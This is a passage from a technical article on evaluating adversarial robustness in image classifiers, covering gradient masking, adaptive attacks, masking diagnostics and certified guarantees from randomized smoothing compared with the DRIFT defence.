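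These results date from early 2025 and say little about what agents can do now, because AI models have improved greatly since then. But they already cast doubt on the idea that an adaptive attack always needs a human expert. The benchmark is an imperfect measure of skill at adaptive attacks, because gradient-free search can break many of the defences without any analysis, and breaking one implementation does not prove that the defence fails in its best form. If agents come to do this work reliably, designers will be able to run adaptive attacks before they publish, and a shortage of experts will no longer protect defences that mask gradients.

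### Is masking only a name for a failed attack?

The definition of gradient masking can be criticized for relying on hindsight. It requires adversarial examples to exist near the input, and researchers usually show that they do by finding them with a stronger attack. Until that happens, a masked network and a robust one can produce the same results. Once it does, researchers can describe almost any gap between two attacks as masking, which makes the explanation hard to refute.

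The network with A3 loses more than 11 points of accuracy between 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, while the network without it loses about 5. Masked gradients or a badly chosen loss could explain the difference. The gradient of cross-entropy misleads the attack, but the gradient of the logits in the same network works well. Masking in this sense describes a combination of a network, a loss and an attack, so naming all three and reporting how many images the weaker attack missed is more informative.

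Evaluators can often tell that an attack's search has failed without running a stronger attack. The signs include a gradient of exactly zero, an attack that fails even with an unlimited budget, and a design that makes the output jump, such as k-winners-take-all. Talluri's AUTO-ART software screens networks for masking before running computationally intensive attacks, and Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did have masked gradients. That figure does not show how many masked networks it missed, and it comes from a single author testing their own software.

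These early diagnoses can't establish that an adversarial example lies within the budget. Calling the clear-bubble ballot classifier masked accurately describes its gradients but would mislead readers about its robustness.

A formal guarantee is a proof that no change below a certain size can cause an error. Guesmi and Shafique compare DRIFT with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee from the votes. For changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5, smoothing guaranteed correct answers on 56.00% of ImageNet images, while DRIFT was 65.13% accurate under attack. They rightly warn against treating the two figures as equivalent. A stronger attack could lower DRIFT's figure, but no attack within this limit can push the smoothed network's accuracy below 56.00%.
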